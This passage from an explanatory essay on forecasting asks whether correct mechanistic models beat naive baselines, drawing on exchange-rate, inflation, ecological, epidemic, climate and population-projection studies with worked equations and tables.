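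The critique may also apply to the exchange-rate models. A rise in interest rates may signal more inflation and a weaker dollar if people expect the central bank to tolerate inflation, but tighter money and a stronger dollar if they expect it to fight inflation. The Federal Reserve changed its operating procedures in October 1979, about halfway through the forecasts that Meese and Rogoff scored, so a coefficient estimated on earlier data could have been badly wrong afterwards. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because the physics of the atmosphere doesn't depend on government policy.

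### How a correct model can lose

A model can fail to beat the random walk even if its structure and coefficients are correct, as Engel and West (2004), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, showed. They treated a foreign currency as an asset, like a share, whose price depends partly on what people expect it to be worth later:

$$s_t = (1-b)f_t + b\,E_t s_{t+1}$$

The symbol f stands for the economic causes of the exchange rate, called fundamentals, such as relative money supplies. E_t means what people expect at time t. The discount factor b, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the expected future price. That future price depends in turn on later fundamentals and prices, and repeated substitution gives the present-value formula:

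$$s_t = (1-b)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} b^j E_t f_{t+j}$$

If b is 0.5 per quarter, half the weight falls on the current quarter. If b is 0.98, only 2% does, and half the weight falls on quarters more than eight years away. Estimates of money demand imply values of 0.97 to 0.98.

Now suppose that growth in relative money supplies is predictable. Each quarter it equals a fraction φ of the previous quarter's growth plus a surprise, ε. The formula then implies

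$$\Delta s_t = \frac{\varphi(1-b)}{1-b\varphi}\,\Delta f_{t-1} + \frac{1}{1-b\varphi}\,\varepsilon_t$$

Only the first term is predictable. If φ is one half and the US money supply grew 2% faster than Germany's last quarter, a forecaster expects it to grow another 1% faster this quarter. Traders saw last quarter's figures too and have already bid up the mark because of the growth they expect, so she can't infer that the mark will rise by about 1% this quarter.

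| Discount factor b | Predicted rise in the mark after 2% money growth | Effect of a 1% surprise | Predictable share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67% | 1.33% | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.18% | 1.82% | 0.3% |
| 0.98 | 0.04% | 1.96% | 0.01% |

With a discount factor of 0.98, a forecaster who knows the true model, its coefficients and all the past data can still predict almost nothing. Engel and West, who had 110 quarters of data, calculate that even at 0.9 it would take more than 1,600 quarters, or 400 years, to show statistically that this exchange rate is not a random walk.

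*Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* (Engel, Mark and West, 2007) argues from this that beating a random walk is too strong a requirement for accepting an exchange-rate model. The theory itself predicts a tie with a "no change" forecast, so a tie does not refute it. But a tie provides little support either, because many false theories are also compatible with unpredictable exchange rates.

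Engel and West therefore looked for a more distinctive prediction. If exchange rates reflect expectations of future fundamentals, today's exchange rate should help predict those fundamentals. They tested this for six countries and six measures, such as relative prices and money supplies, with data from 1974 to 2001. Nine of the 36 tests were significant at the 5% level, when chance would produce about two. Only one test was significant in the opposite direction, from fundamentals to exchange rates. But this contrast disappeared in the data after mid-1990, where nine tests were significant in each direction. Engel and West were cautious about the link and accepted that unobserved causes that follow a random walk could also explain how exchange rates behave.

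Their account also depends on the discount factor, which economists have to infer. *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: Closing a Two-Country Model* objects that in a complete model of two economies, a discount factor of one implies joint movements in exchange rates and fundamentals that do not match the data.

### Rogoff's reply

In *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"* (2008), written 25 years after his original test, Kenneth Rogoff accepts that discounting might explain why fundamentals help so little in predicting exchange rates, but denies that it explains the models' ex post failure. The equations that he and Meese tested contain actual interest rates, which already include people's expectations, so the models did not need to project years ahead. If they still fitted badly, he argues, the cause must be unstable coefficients, a wrong specification or some other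 problem.

One candidate is an input that nobody can observe directly. Investors may demand an extra return, called a risk premium, for holding one currency and not another. In terms of the premium on foreign currency, ρ, the same asset-price model becomes

$$s_t = f_t + \frac{b}{1-b}(r_t - r_t^* + \rho_t)$$

With b at 0.98, the fraction is 49. If interest rates stayed the same, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the quarterly premium would mean that people expect the foreign currency to gain more, and its price today would be 4.9% higher. Earlier work by Rogoff and Maurice Obstfeld had found that small shocks to the premium can have large and lasting effects on exchange rates. The mechanism could therefore be right and still fail an ex post test, because the tester can only enter inputs that someone has measured. But this is also an easy excuse after a failure, since an unobserved premium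 can account for any error.

### Better results at longer horizons

The best evidence of skill in exchange-rate forecasts made well in advance comes from horizons of more than two years, whereas weather forecasts lose skill as the lead time grows. Rogoff credits Nelson Mark's 1995 paper with the first formal demonstration that monetary models can explain part of long-run exchange-rate movements.

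Slow price adjustment would produce this pattern. Rogoff reports that half of a departure from purchasing power parity disappears in two to four years. If half disappears in three years and the dollar is 20% too expensive against the mark, the model predicts that the dollar will fall about 0.4% in the first month, while the random walk's typical error for one month is over 3%. Over three years, the model predicts a fall of 10%, which is much easier to distinguish from the noise.

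Long horizons leave few independent cases. Meese and Rogoff had just over eight years of data, or fewer than three separate three-year periods. At 36 months, forecasts using their best coefficients had errors about 30% smaller than the random walk's for the flexible-price model and about 50% smaller for the other two. But they had picked these coefficients after seeing the results, and the best values changed from one horizon to the next. In 1999 the economist Lutz Kilian argued that Mark's statistical tests had overstated the evidence for long-run predictability. On the theoretical side, *Can long-horizon forecasts beat the random walk under the Engel-West explanation?* finds that they generally can't if the fundamentals are observable and contain a random-walk component, as Engel and West assume, but that they can do much better if those assumptions fail in a particular way.

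Models also do well immediately after news. When an announcement leads markets to expect higher interest rates, the currency tends to rise, as the models predict. Between one month and one year, however, other influences seem to outweigh this effect. Rogoff considers these horizons the most relevant for policy, and the models performed worst at them. He makes an exception for countries such as Australia, New Zealand and Canada, whose currencies move closely with the world prices of the commodities they export.

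### Later tests of exchange-rate models

Rogoff had expected the models to improve as markets developed and data accumulated. In a follow-up, *Was it Real?*, Meese and Rogoff found that the models did somewhat less badly in the Reagan years, but it is hard to know whether such gains will last. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Nineties*, Cheung, Chinn and Garcia Pascual tested newer theories, including models based on productivity and on interest rate parity, the idea that differences in interest rates offset expected changes in exchange rates. They found that no model was very successful overall and suggested that a model that worked for one currency might not work for another.

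Engel and colleagues report better forecasts from pooling many countries and looking further ahead. Rogoff thinks part of this success depends on the benchmark. Some studies compare models with a random walk with drift, which extends the currency's average past trend and is usually easier to beat than "no change". The statistical test also matters, because the Clark–West test corrects for the disadvantage of estimating coefficients and can therefore favour a model whose actual errors are larger than the random walk's. Such a result is evidence for the mechanism, but someone who needs a forecast would still do better with "no change". Barbara Rossi concluded in a 2013 survey that whether models beat the random walk depends on the inputs, horizon, period, model and method of evaluation.

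*Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (Engel and Wu, 2024) makes the most optimistic claim, that a standard model now fits the dollar very well against the other major currencies. The model includes real interest rates, expected inflation, the US trade balance and measures of global risk and demand for liquidity. Its fit was poor from the 1970s to the early 1990s and has improved almost continuously since. Engel and Wu credit better monetary policy, in particular inflation targeting, which they say has removed the scope for self-fulfilling expectations. If they are right, the usefulness of a mechanism can depend on the policy in place.

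Their main measures of fit, such as the share of variance explained, show how well a model matches the data used to estimate it. The 1970s models also did reasonably well by that standard before Meese and Rogoff tested them on new data. Fitting today's exchange rate with today's global risk is much easier than forecasting either. The better fit is therefore stronger evidence about what moves the dollar than about whether anyone can predict it.

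### Forecasting inflation

Inflation forecasters had a similar disappointment. Their models used the Phillips curve and a quantity called the NAIRU, the unemployment rate at which inflation stays steady. In the simplest version, the change in inflation over the next year is

$$\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t = -a(u_t - u^*)$$

where u is unemployment and u* is the NAIRU. If a is 0.5 and unemployment is one point below the NAIRU, inflation should rise by half a point. The naive forecast, that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year, amounts to setting a to zero.

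Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, compared this naive forecast with three sets of NAIRU forecasts over the previous 15 years: those from a textbook model, those from two more elaborate models, and those of the Federal Reserve. None was more accurate than the naive forecast, and they predicted whether inflation would rise or fall about as well as a coin flip.

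James Stock and Mark Watson later surveyed the research since 1993 and repeated the comparisons with consistent data and methods. They found that Phillips-curve forecasts were better than other forecasts that used several variables, but did better than a good forecast based on past inflation alone in some periods and worse in others. Atkeson and Ohanian's result therefore depended partly on the years they examined, though a forecaster can benefit from the periods that favor the Phillips curve only by recognizing them in advance.

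### The models of central banks

Many central banks adopted a newer kind of model, the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. It derives the whole economy's behaviour from the choices of households and firms, their expectations and the central bank's policy. Because its people revise their plans when policy changes, the model should be less vulnerable to the Lucas critique. Edge and Gürkaynak recount that DSGE models forecast about as well as statistical methods and central banks' official forecasts, and sometimes better, which people took as evidence that the models had captured how the economy works.

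Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, also judged the forecasts in absolute terms. A standard DSGE model predicted inflation and economic growth very poorly, and so did the statistical methods and the official forecasts. The models' reputation therefore came from doing as well as other methods that were themselves poor.

Much of this research covers the Great Moderation, the unusually calm period that began in the mid-1980s and preceded the 2008 housing crash. Successful policy may have made inflation harder to predict in those years. If a central bank offsets every rise in inflation that it can foresee, only the unforeseeable part remains, and the naive forecast becomes very hard to beat. A good thermostat has a similar effect. The boiler burns more fuel on cold days and the house stays at 20 degrees, so fuel use doesn't help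 predict the indoor temperature, even though the boiler heats the house.

The DSGE model also implies that, under strong monetary policy, departures of inflation from its target should be unpredictable. But Edge and Gürkaynak point out that a wrong model may imply the same thing, and they conclude that forecasting ability during the Great Moderation is a poor way to judge models.

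## Controlled tests in which the true mechanism is known

When an economic model is less accurate than a naive forecast, nobody can be sure whether its equations were wrong. A simulation removes that doubt because the researcher writes the equations and uses them to generate the data. The researcher then tests how well someone who knows the equations can predict the rest of the series. Ecologists have run such tests on simulated animal populations, and knowing the right equations did not always lead to accurate forecasts.

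### A correct model that lost

Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, generated noisy data from four population models. They fitted each series with the model that had produced it, using 50 years of data to estimate the parameters, and compared its forecasts with those of model-free methods, which include no biological mechanisms. One of these methods, state-space reconstruction, searches the record for times when the population was changing in a similar way and forecasts from what happened next.

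The model-free methods were more accurate than the correct models. They were also more accurate on seven series from laboratory colonies of flour beetles, whose numbers swing widely because the beetles eat their own young. Other researchers had modelled this cannibalism and shown in experiments that their equations predicted when a colony would hold steady, cycle or fluctuate chaotically. The true equations for real beetles are unknown, so it is less certain that the model is correct here than in the simulations, but few models in ecology have passed such a demanding test.

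In the simulations, Perretti and colleagues could compare the fitted parameters with the true ones, and they were often far apart. The simplest of the four models, the logistic map, helps to explain why:

$$N_{t+1} = r N_t (1 - N_t/K)$$

N is the population, r is its growth rate, and K sets the scale. If r is a little below 3, the population settles at a steady level. Between 3 and about 3.5 it cycles, and above about 3.57 it can become chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting population grow large. With r at 3.7 and K at 1, a population that starts at 0.40 reaches 0.53 after ten steps, while one that starts at 0.41 reaches 0.83.

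### A dispute about the fitting method

In *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, Hartig and Dormann (2013) argued that the fault lay in how Perretti and colleagues had estimated the parameters. Perretti and colleagues' method judged each value of r by how well it fit the whole 50-step series. In a chaotic system, even the true value fits badly, because any small error at the start soon makes the calculated population diverge from the real one.

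A wrong value of r that gives a steady population near the long-run average can score better than the true value. In the long run, the true model's error is √2 times that of the steady forecast, for the same reason that a detailed weather forecast eventually does worse than climatology. The fitting method therefore tended to pick values of r that were too low and to treat the remaining swings as counting errors.

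Hartig and Dormann repeated the test on the logistic map. They simulated 50 populations for 100 steps each, with r at 3.7 and a typical counting error of about 20%, then fitted the model to the first half of each series and tested it on the second. The original method again underestimated r. They then divided the 50 fitting steps into ten segments of five and estimated the starting population of each segment separately, so that errors had little time to grow. This almost eliminated the bias, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those made with the true parameters. When they varied r from 3.2 to 3.9, the original method's bias appeared once r was high enough to make the population chaotic.

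They concluded that the correct model, properly fitted, beats the model-free methods at short range. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence of bias. They compared their model's errors with the published errors of the model-free methods rather than running those methods again, and they tested only one of the four models. Each test forecast also started from the true population size, as in the original study, whereas an ecologist in the field would have only an uncertain count.

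Perretti and colleagues replied that nobody has the true model outside a simulation, and called the assumption that someone does "the true model myth". In their new example, the fitted logistic model often implied a stable population when the population was actually chaotic, and state-space reconstruction had substantially smaller errors. This is a good reason for caution about real populations. But the title of their original paper made a different claim, that model-free methods beat the *correct* model. Hartig and Dormann seem to be right to dispute that claim, at least for the logistic map.

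A later paper, *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, accepts both reasons why a mechanistic model can forecast less accurately than a model-free method, but argues that its user can check how far to trust its forecasts. If a fitted model can't generate data that look like the real series, its forecasts are probably unreliable. If it can, the user can generate many artificial series from the model, forecast them, and measure the typical error. The paper argues that model-free forecasts had no comparable check.

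Epidemiologists have run into the fitting problem with real data. Lee and colleagues used several models to forecast cholera in Haiti, and most of their forecasts matched the disease's later disappearance poorly. *Informing policy via dynamic models* reports a reanalysis that used the same data and models and much of the same code, but fitted the models more carefully and started the forecasts from a state consistent with the latest case counts. All the refitted models gave a moderate probability that cholera would disappear. The modellers already knew the outcome, so this was not a fair test of forecasting, but it does show that the same mechanism can support opposite policy advice depending on how it is fitted.

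### Bias, variance and noise

A correct model can lose even when the fitting method has no fault. The expected squared error of a forecast has three components:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is how far off the forecasts would be on average if the forecaster repeated the exercise with many different samples of past data. Variance is how much the forecasts would differ between samples, because each sample gives slightly different parameter estimates. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

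Suppose a biologist forecasts a fish stock, in thousands of fish, from 20 years of counts. A naive rule with nothing to estimate is too low by 2 on average, which adds 4 to its expected squared error. The correct model has no bias, but uncertainty in its parameters adds a variance of 6. Noise adds 3 to both, so the naive rule has the smaller error, 7 against 9. The parameter variance is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data, so four times as much data would reduce it to 1.5 and the correct model's error to 4.5.

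| Years of data | Naive rule: bias² + noise | Correct model: variance + noise | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Naive rule |
| 30 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Tie |
| 80 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 | Correct model |

The biologist's understanding of the fish is the same in every row, but with fewer than 30 years of counts, she would make better forecasts by ignoring it.

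The example assumes that the correct model is unbiased, but the logistic map shows that it can be biased. The equation was correct, but fitting it by comparing long runs with the data produced biased parameters, so a longer series would not necessarily have helped. Estimation variance also does not explain every failure. Meese and Rogoff took their exchange-rate coefficients from theory instead of estimating them, and the models still forecast less accurately than a random walk at horizons under a year.

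A mechanism can also reduce variance, because it rules out patterns that a purely statistical model would have to consider. Gelman (2012), in *The last word on the Canadian lynx series*, describes a test on this 114-year record, which statisticians often use to test their methods. Cavan Reilly and Angelique Zeringue fitted a simple predator-prey model to the first 80 years and forecast the other 34. The model's root-mean-square error was 1,480, compared with 1,600 for a standard statistical model with more than twice as many parameters. An improvement of about 7.5% on a single series is suggestive at most, and the rough prior information about plausible parameter values that Reilly and Zeringue gave their model may account for some of it.

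Forecasters can also keep only the part of the mechanism that the data can support. *Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems* (2017) replaces some of a model's equations with a model-free method, which leaves fewer parameters to estimate. In tests on a simple chaotic system, simulated nerve cells and flour beetles, this improved short-range forecasts when the parameters were very uncertain.

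### Some events are easier to predict than others

The unpredictable share of an outcome also varies within a single system. Yang, Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *Hierarchy of extreme-event predictability in turbulence revealed by machine learning*, simulated a turbulent fluid from its known equations and trained a neural network on the results without giving it the equations. They then measured how far ahead the network could predict 211 sudden bursts of swirling motion more accurately than a forecast based on the long-run distribution of the swirling (climatology).

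The researchers measured how long forecast skill lasted in Lyapunov times, the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Skill disappeared within one or two Lyapunov times for most bursts but lasted more than four for some. The long-lasting cases came from large, stable groups of vortices, and deleting fine detail from the starting state made little difference. When the researchers ran the real equations from slightly different starting states, they got a consistent ranking of which bursts were more predictable.

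Two events in the same fluid, under the same equations, had very different skill horizons, which complicates the explanation that success depends mostly on a short horizon. The exact horizons deserve some caution because Yang and colleagues scored only bursts that happened, which ignores false alarms.

### Forecasting contests in the field

A contest can have every team forecast the same quantities and can compare their forecasts with the same baseline, although nobody knows the true equations outside the laboratory. The Ecological Forecasting Initiative, a network of researchers, runs one for the US National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON), which monitors lakes, forests and other ecosystems. Teams submit their forecasts before the measurements arrive.

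*What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* (Olsson et al., 2025) analysed a year of the contest's forecasts for seven lakes, made one to 30 days ahead. Only 10 of 29 models beat the baseline for water temperature, and 6 of 15 for dissolved oxygen. Process-based models, the ecologists' term for models built on a mechanism, were generally among the best for temperature. Skill fell as the lead time grew. Water temperature suits process-based models because it follows from well-understood physics and depends heavily on air temperature, which weather services already forecast.

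The true mechanism is not known for animal populations. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* cites a comparison in which the most accurate model for some wild populations used the latest count as its forecast. It also cites cases in which statistical models of where species live outperformed more mechanistic ones. Process-based models should in principle handle new conditions better, but the paper calls this a suggested advantage.

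Salmon forecasts somewhat support model-free methods. Fisheries scientists had added ocean conditions to their standard equation for sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River, but the forecasts did not improve. Ye, Beamish and colleagues (2015), in *Equation-free mechanistic ecosystem forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling*, used the same environmental data in a form of state-space reconstruction, and forecasts for the nine largest stocks improved significantly. The ocean seems to affect a stock differently depending on the stock's state, which a fixed equation easily misses. Quanta Magazine (2015) reports that the method also gave the most precise forecast of the 2014 run, but that is only one year. The contrast is less clear in Alaska. Ovando, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Improving forecasts of sockeye salmon (Oncorhynchus nerka) with parametric and nonparametric models*, tested both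 kinds of model on past runs in Bristol Bay, where individual models reduced the error by an average of 15% against a benchmark.

Influenza forecasters have a longer record. Their usual mechanistic model divides people into those who can catch the disease, those who have it and those who have recovered, and calculates how fast people move between the groups. *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting in the United States* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) compared 22 models over seven seasons. More than half were consistently more accurate than the average of past seasons when forecasting one, two and three weeks ahead. Statistical models did about as well as mechanistic models or slightly better, by margins too small to matter in practice.

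During the COVID-19 pandemic, a similar project collected weekly forecasts of US deaths. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that about two thirds of the models beat a naive baseline, and that a combination of the submitted forecasts was the most consistently accurate. Errors were three to five times as large for forecasts 20 weeks ahead as for forecasts one week ahead.

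In theory, a mechanistic model should help most when conditions change. *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model* notes that a curve fitted during a lockdown will probably fail once the lockdown ends, whereas a model of transmission can represent the change. But the forecaster still has to estimate many parameters from case counts and guess when the lockdown will end.

Transmission models have done better against a weaker baseline. *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease* reports that three such models consistently beat a standard statistical method at forecasting one to six months ahead. Part of the gain came from the scoring rule, which penalized the statistical method for its very broad forecast ranges. The forecasts were retrospective, and the models substantially underpredicted an unusual peak in February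 2008.

### Simple and complex methods

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods. It counted a method as simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand how it works. None of the papers contained evidence that, on balance, favoured complexity. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average.

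The review is often relevant to mechanism-based forecasts, because adding causes usually adds parameters, and each parameter adds variance. But mechanistic models aren't always more complex. The predator-prey model of the lynx was both the mechanistic competitor and the simpler one, while a neural network can have millions of parameters and no causal account. The review also averages over such varied methods and subjects that a forecaster can't use the result to decide what to do in a particular case. Physical weather models are very complex by the review's definition, yet they beat climatology for many days ahead.

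## Climate, population and resource projections scored decades later

Someone who projects the climate or the world's population 30 years ahead has only one outcome to check the projection against, and often sees it after retiring. In the meantime, governments, companies and families make choices that no model of the atmosphere or of ageing can predict, so scoring the projection fairly requires some form of ex post test.

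Climate projections are fairly easy to score decades later because they are conditional. Modellers calculate how much the world will warm if greenhouse gases follow a stated path, rather than forecasting how much coal people will burn. They usually publish projections for several paths.

### Seventeen climate projections

A climate model takes forcing as its input and calculates how the temperature responds. Forcing is the change in the balance between the energy the planet receives from the sun and the energy it sends back to space, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). Greenhouse gases raise it, while volcanic dust and many kinds of air pollution lower it.

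Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, scored projections published between 1970 and 2007 against the temperatures that followed, up to 2017. They left the 2007 projection out of the main count because ten years was too short to judge it, which left 17. They scored each one twice, first on warming over time and then on warming per unit of forcing. For the second score they used

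$$\text{implied response} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

where ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the rise in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 W/m² is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 0.60 °C of warming from a rise in forcing of 1.2 W/m², and forcing actually rose by 0.9 W/m² and the world warmed by 0.45 °C. The projection was a third too warm, but the implied response is 1.85 °C in both cases, so the modeller was wrong only about the gases.

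On warming over time, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations, within the margin of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little. On the second score, 14 were consistent, including five that had failed the first. One projection that had passed the first score failed the second.

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
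|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1981, scenario 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| UN climate panel (IPCC), 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

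The benchmark is "no change" in temperature. That was a reasonable naive forecast in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. It was less reasonable by 1990, and extending the recent warming would have been a harder benchmark to beat.

Only Mitchell's projection succeeded on the first score but failed on the second. Like several others from the 1970s, it left out the time the oceans take to warm up, which made the temperature respond too strongly, and every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. The two errors roughly cancelled. Wallace Broecker, who made the 1975 projection, later published a paper called *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*. The second score also showed a bad mechanism in Rasool and Schneider's model, which had an unusually low sensitivity to carbon dioxide and failed on both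 scores.

The average skill was 0.69 on both scores, so correcting the inputs did not improve the typical projection's score. It mainly helped projections whose inputs were far off. Consistency is also easier on the second score, because nobody knows the actual forcing exactly and the margins of error are wider. The 17 results are not independent, since they cover overlapping decades on the same planet. In an article about the study, RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concludes that current models are "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". The evidence supports this for the pace of global warming, but not for rainfall or regional climate, which Hausfather and colleagues did not score.

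### Hansen's three scenarios

In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published three projections from one climate model. The projections became famous through Hansen's testimony to Congress. Each scenario specified future concentrations of the main greenhouse gases and a few volcanic eruptions (RealClimate 2007). Forcing grew exponentially in Scenario A, grew more slowly in Scenario B, which Hansen's team called "perhaps the most plausible", and stopped rising after 2000 in Scenario C.

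Scenario B overestimated the warming from 1988 to 2017 by about 54%. According to Hausfather and colleagues, its forcing also rose 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened, and Scenario A's rose 97% faster. With the right forcing, the model would still have overestimated the warming by about a fifth (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21), which matches the skill of 0.79 in the table and is within the margin of error. Some of that excess arises because the models report air temperatures everywhere, while the observations use water temperatures over the sea, which lowers the observed trend by around 7%.

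Hansen's team was wrong about particular gases. Skeptical Science, a climate website, compared the scenarios with measurements up to 2010 and found that carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide had stayed closest to Scenario B. Methane and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans were closest to Scenario C, or lower. Governments had agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, and Hansen could not have predicted from atmospheric physics how well that treaty would work.

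The climate scientist Pat Michaels told the US House of Representatives that Hansen's 1988 forecast was "an astounding failure", saying the world had warmed by less than a quarter of what Hansen predicted. Writing for Skeptical Science, dana1981 (2010) calls this a misrepresentation. Michaels spoke of a single prediction, but Hansen had published three, each assuming a different path for greenhouse gases.

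Observed warming has moved closer to Scenario B in recent years. RealClimate (2018) estimated that with realistic forcing the scenario would have warmed by 0.20–0.22 °C per decade, close to the trend observed at the time. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026 with temperatures through 2025, puts the observed trend since 1984 at 0.23 °C per decade, compared with 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15 °C in Scenarios A, B and C. Scenario B's trend is therefore about 26% too high. This figure isn't corrected for forcing, and it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 54%, which starts in 1988. A few hot years at the end of a series can also raise the observed trend.

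The evaluators are not entirely independent. Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the 2020 study and helped found RealClimate, works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his model. But the data and code are public, and not all the scores are favorable. Scenario C came from the same model as the other two scenarios and failed the second test. Hausfather and colleagues attribute this to the test's assumption that temperature keeps pace with forcing. Because the oceans respond slowly, warming continues for a while after forcing levels off, which makes the implied response too high. The correction works for modest errors in the inputs but not for a path as different from reality as Scenario C.

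RealClimate notes that some models in the generation released from about 2019 are too sensitive to greenhouse gases to be consistent with past observations. The blog therefore also shows a subset that leaves out the most and least sensitive models, and this subset matches the observed warming well. This match is weaker evidence than Hansen's, because the choice of models was based partly on the observations.

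### Why true inputs helped here

Meese and Rogoff also supplied the true inputs to their exchange-rate models, but this did not help at horizons of up to a year. Their test was whether a model beat the random walk, whereas Hausfather and colleagues tested whether a projection was consistent with the observations, and rescaled old projections instead of rerunning the old models. Even so, the climate models had clear skill against "no change", and the projections with the worst inputs improved sharply once the evaluators accounted for the errors in those inputs.

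One reason is that the Lucas critique does not apply to climate physics. People affect the climate mostly through emissions, which modellers can treat as an outside input.

The other reason is the long horizon. Climate projections, unlike weather forecasts, do better over longer periods. At 0.2 °C per decade, a year's warming is 0.02 °C, which ordinary swings of about 0.1 °C easily hide. After 30 years the warming is 0.6 °C. Models that did well over decades would therefore have shown almost no skill at predicting next year's temperature. Exchange-rate models also did best at horizons of several years. The second explanation, that forecasts succeed because their horizon is short, fails for outcomes that accumulate slowly under a steady cause.

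### Arrhenius and the links on either side

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature in the 1890s. In modern notation, his rule is

$$\Delta T = S \log_2(C/C_0)$$

where C₀ and C are the old and new concentrations of carbon dioxide and S is the eventual warming from each doubling. If S is 3 °C, a rise of 50% in the concentration eventually warms the world by about 1.8 °C, and a fourfold rise by 6 °C.

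In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on long-term risks from AI, asked Jonah Sinick to examine old attempts to plan decades ahead. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* summarizes his findings. Arrhenius's equation is still in use, but he greatly underestimated how quickly people would burn fossil fuels. He expected warming to benefit humanity, while scientists now expect it to be harmful overall.

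The rule gives the amount of warming from a doubling of the concentration, but not when the doubling will happen. The concentration doubles in almost 700 years if it grows by 0.1% a year, and in about 140 years if it grows by 0.5%. Someone who knew S exactly could therefore still be wrong about the date by centuries. The rule also doesn't cover harvests, floods or heatwaves, so Arrhenius had to judge the effect on people without any comparable mechanism. A sound mechanism for one step of an argument can make the guesses before and after it seem more credible than they are. MIRI points out that if Arrhenius's contemporaries had believed him and burned more fuel to help humanity, they would probably have done harm.

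### Counting people who are already born

Population projections rest on simple accounting. Over five years,

$$P_{t+5} = P_t + \text{births} - \text{deaths} + \text{net migration}$$

Demographers project each age group separately. People aged 20 to 24 today will be 25 to 29 in five years, apart from those who die or move away. Demographers calculate births by multiplying the number of women at each age by an assumed birth rate, then repeat the process for the next five years.

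The accounting in a population projection can't be wrong, so errors come from the starting count or the assumed rates. Errors in the rates take a long time to matter because most people alive today will still be alive in 30 or 40 years, and a census has usually counted them. If a country of 10 million people has 200,000 births a year and a forecaster expects 10% too many, the projected total is only 1% too high after five years.

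The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared old United Nations projections for the year 2000 with the later estimate of 6.06 billion people. In 1958 the UN had projected 6.28 billion, an error of 3.6% over more than 40 years that included wars, famines and the introduction of new contraceptives. Projections made since then had an average error of 2.8%, and the largest error, from the 1968 projection, was 7%. Every projection was too high, mainly because birth rates in several countries fell faster than demographers expected.

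Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) is more favourable, finding that most world projections since 1968 were within 1–2% of the latest estimates and that none missed by more than 5%. The two reviews differ on the 1968 projection, possibly because the UN keeps revising its estimates of past populations. It changed its estimate of the 1950 population 17 times between 1951 and 1996.

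These figures measure accuracy but not skill, because neither review compares the UN projections with a naive forecast, such as one that assumes a constant growth rate. Expressing errors as a percentage of total population can also make them look small. If a population grows from 4 to 6 billion and the projection was 6.2 billion, the error is about 3% of the total but 10% of the growth.

Population projection errors are larger for individual countries than for the world total, where they partly cancel out. The National Research Council found an average error for countries of 4.8% at five years and 17% at 30 years. At 20 years, errors were 19% for countries with under a million people and 4% for those with over 100 million. For industrialized countries, Keilman (1998) concludes that older forecasts were useful for perhaps 10 to 15 years and certainly not longer. He also reports that more sophisticated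 methods had brought little improvement.

The UN's population projections were most accurate for people who had already been born and faced little risk of dying. Up to about 15 years ahead, its projections for people aged roughly 15 to 64 were within 2% for the major world regions. In 15-year projections for Europe and North America, the UN expected 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people over 80. The demographers, method and horizon were the same for all three groups, but the number of small children depended on future birth rates and the number of very old people on improvements in survival. In 20-year projections the accurate group began at about age 20, and in 25-year projections at about 25, so it again left out everyone born after the projection was made. This is good evidence for the first explanation, a well-measured mechanism, and specifically for the importance of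 the starting state.

Inaccurate starting counts accounted for at least 60% of the error in five-year projections of countries' populations, but only about 10% in 30-year projections. Some counts were badly wrong; Nigeria's 1991 census, for example, led the UN to lower its estimates of the country's population by almost 30%. Over longer periods, wrong assumptions about births caused three to four times as much error as wrong assumptions about deaths.

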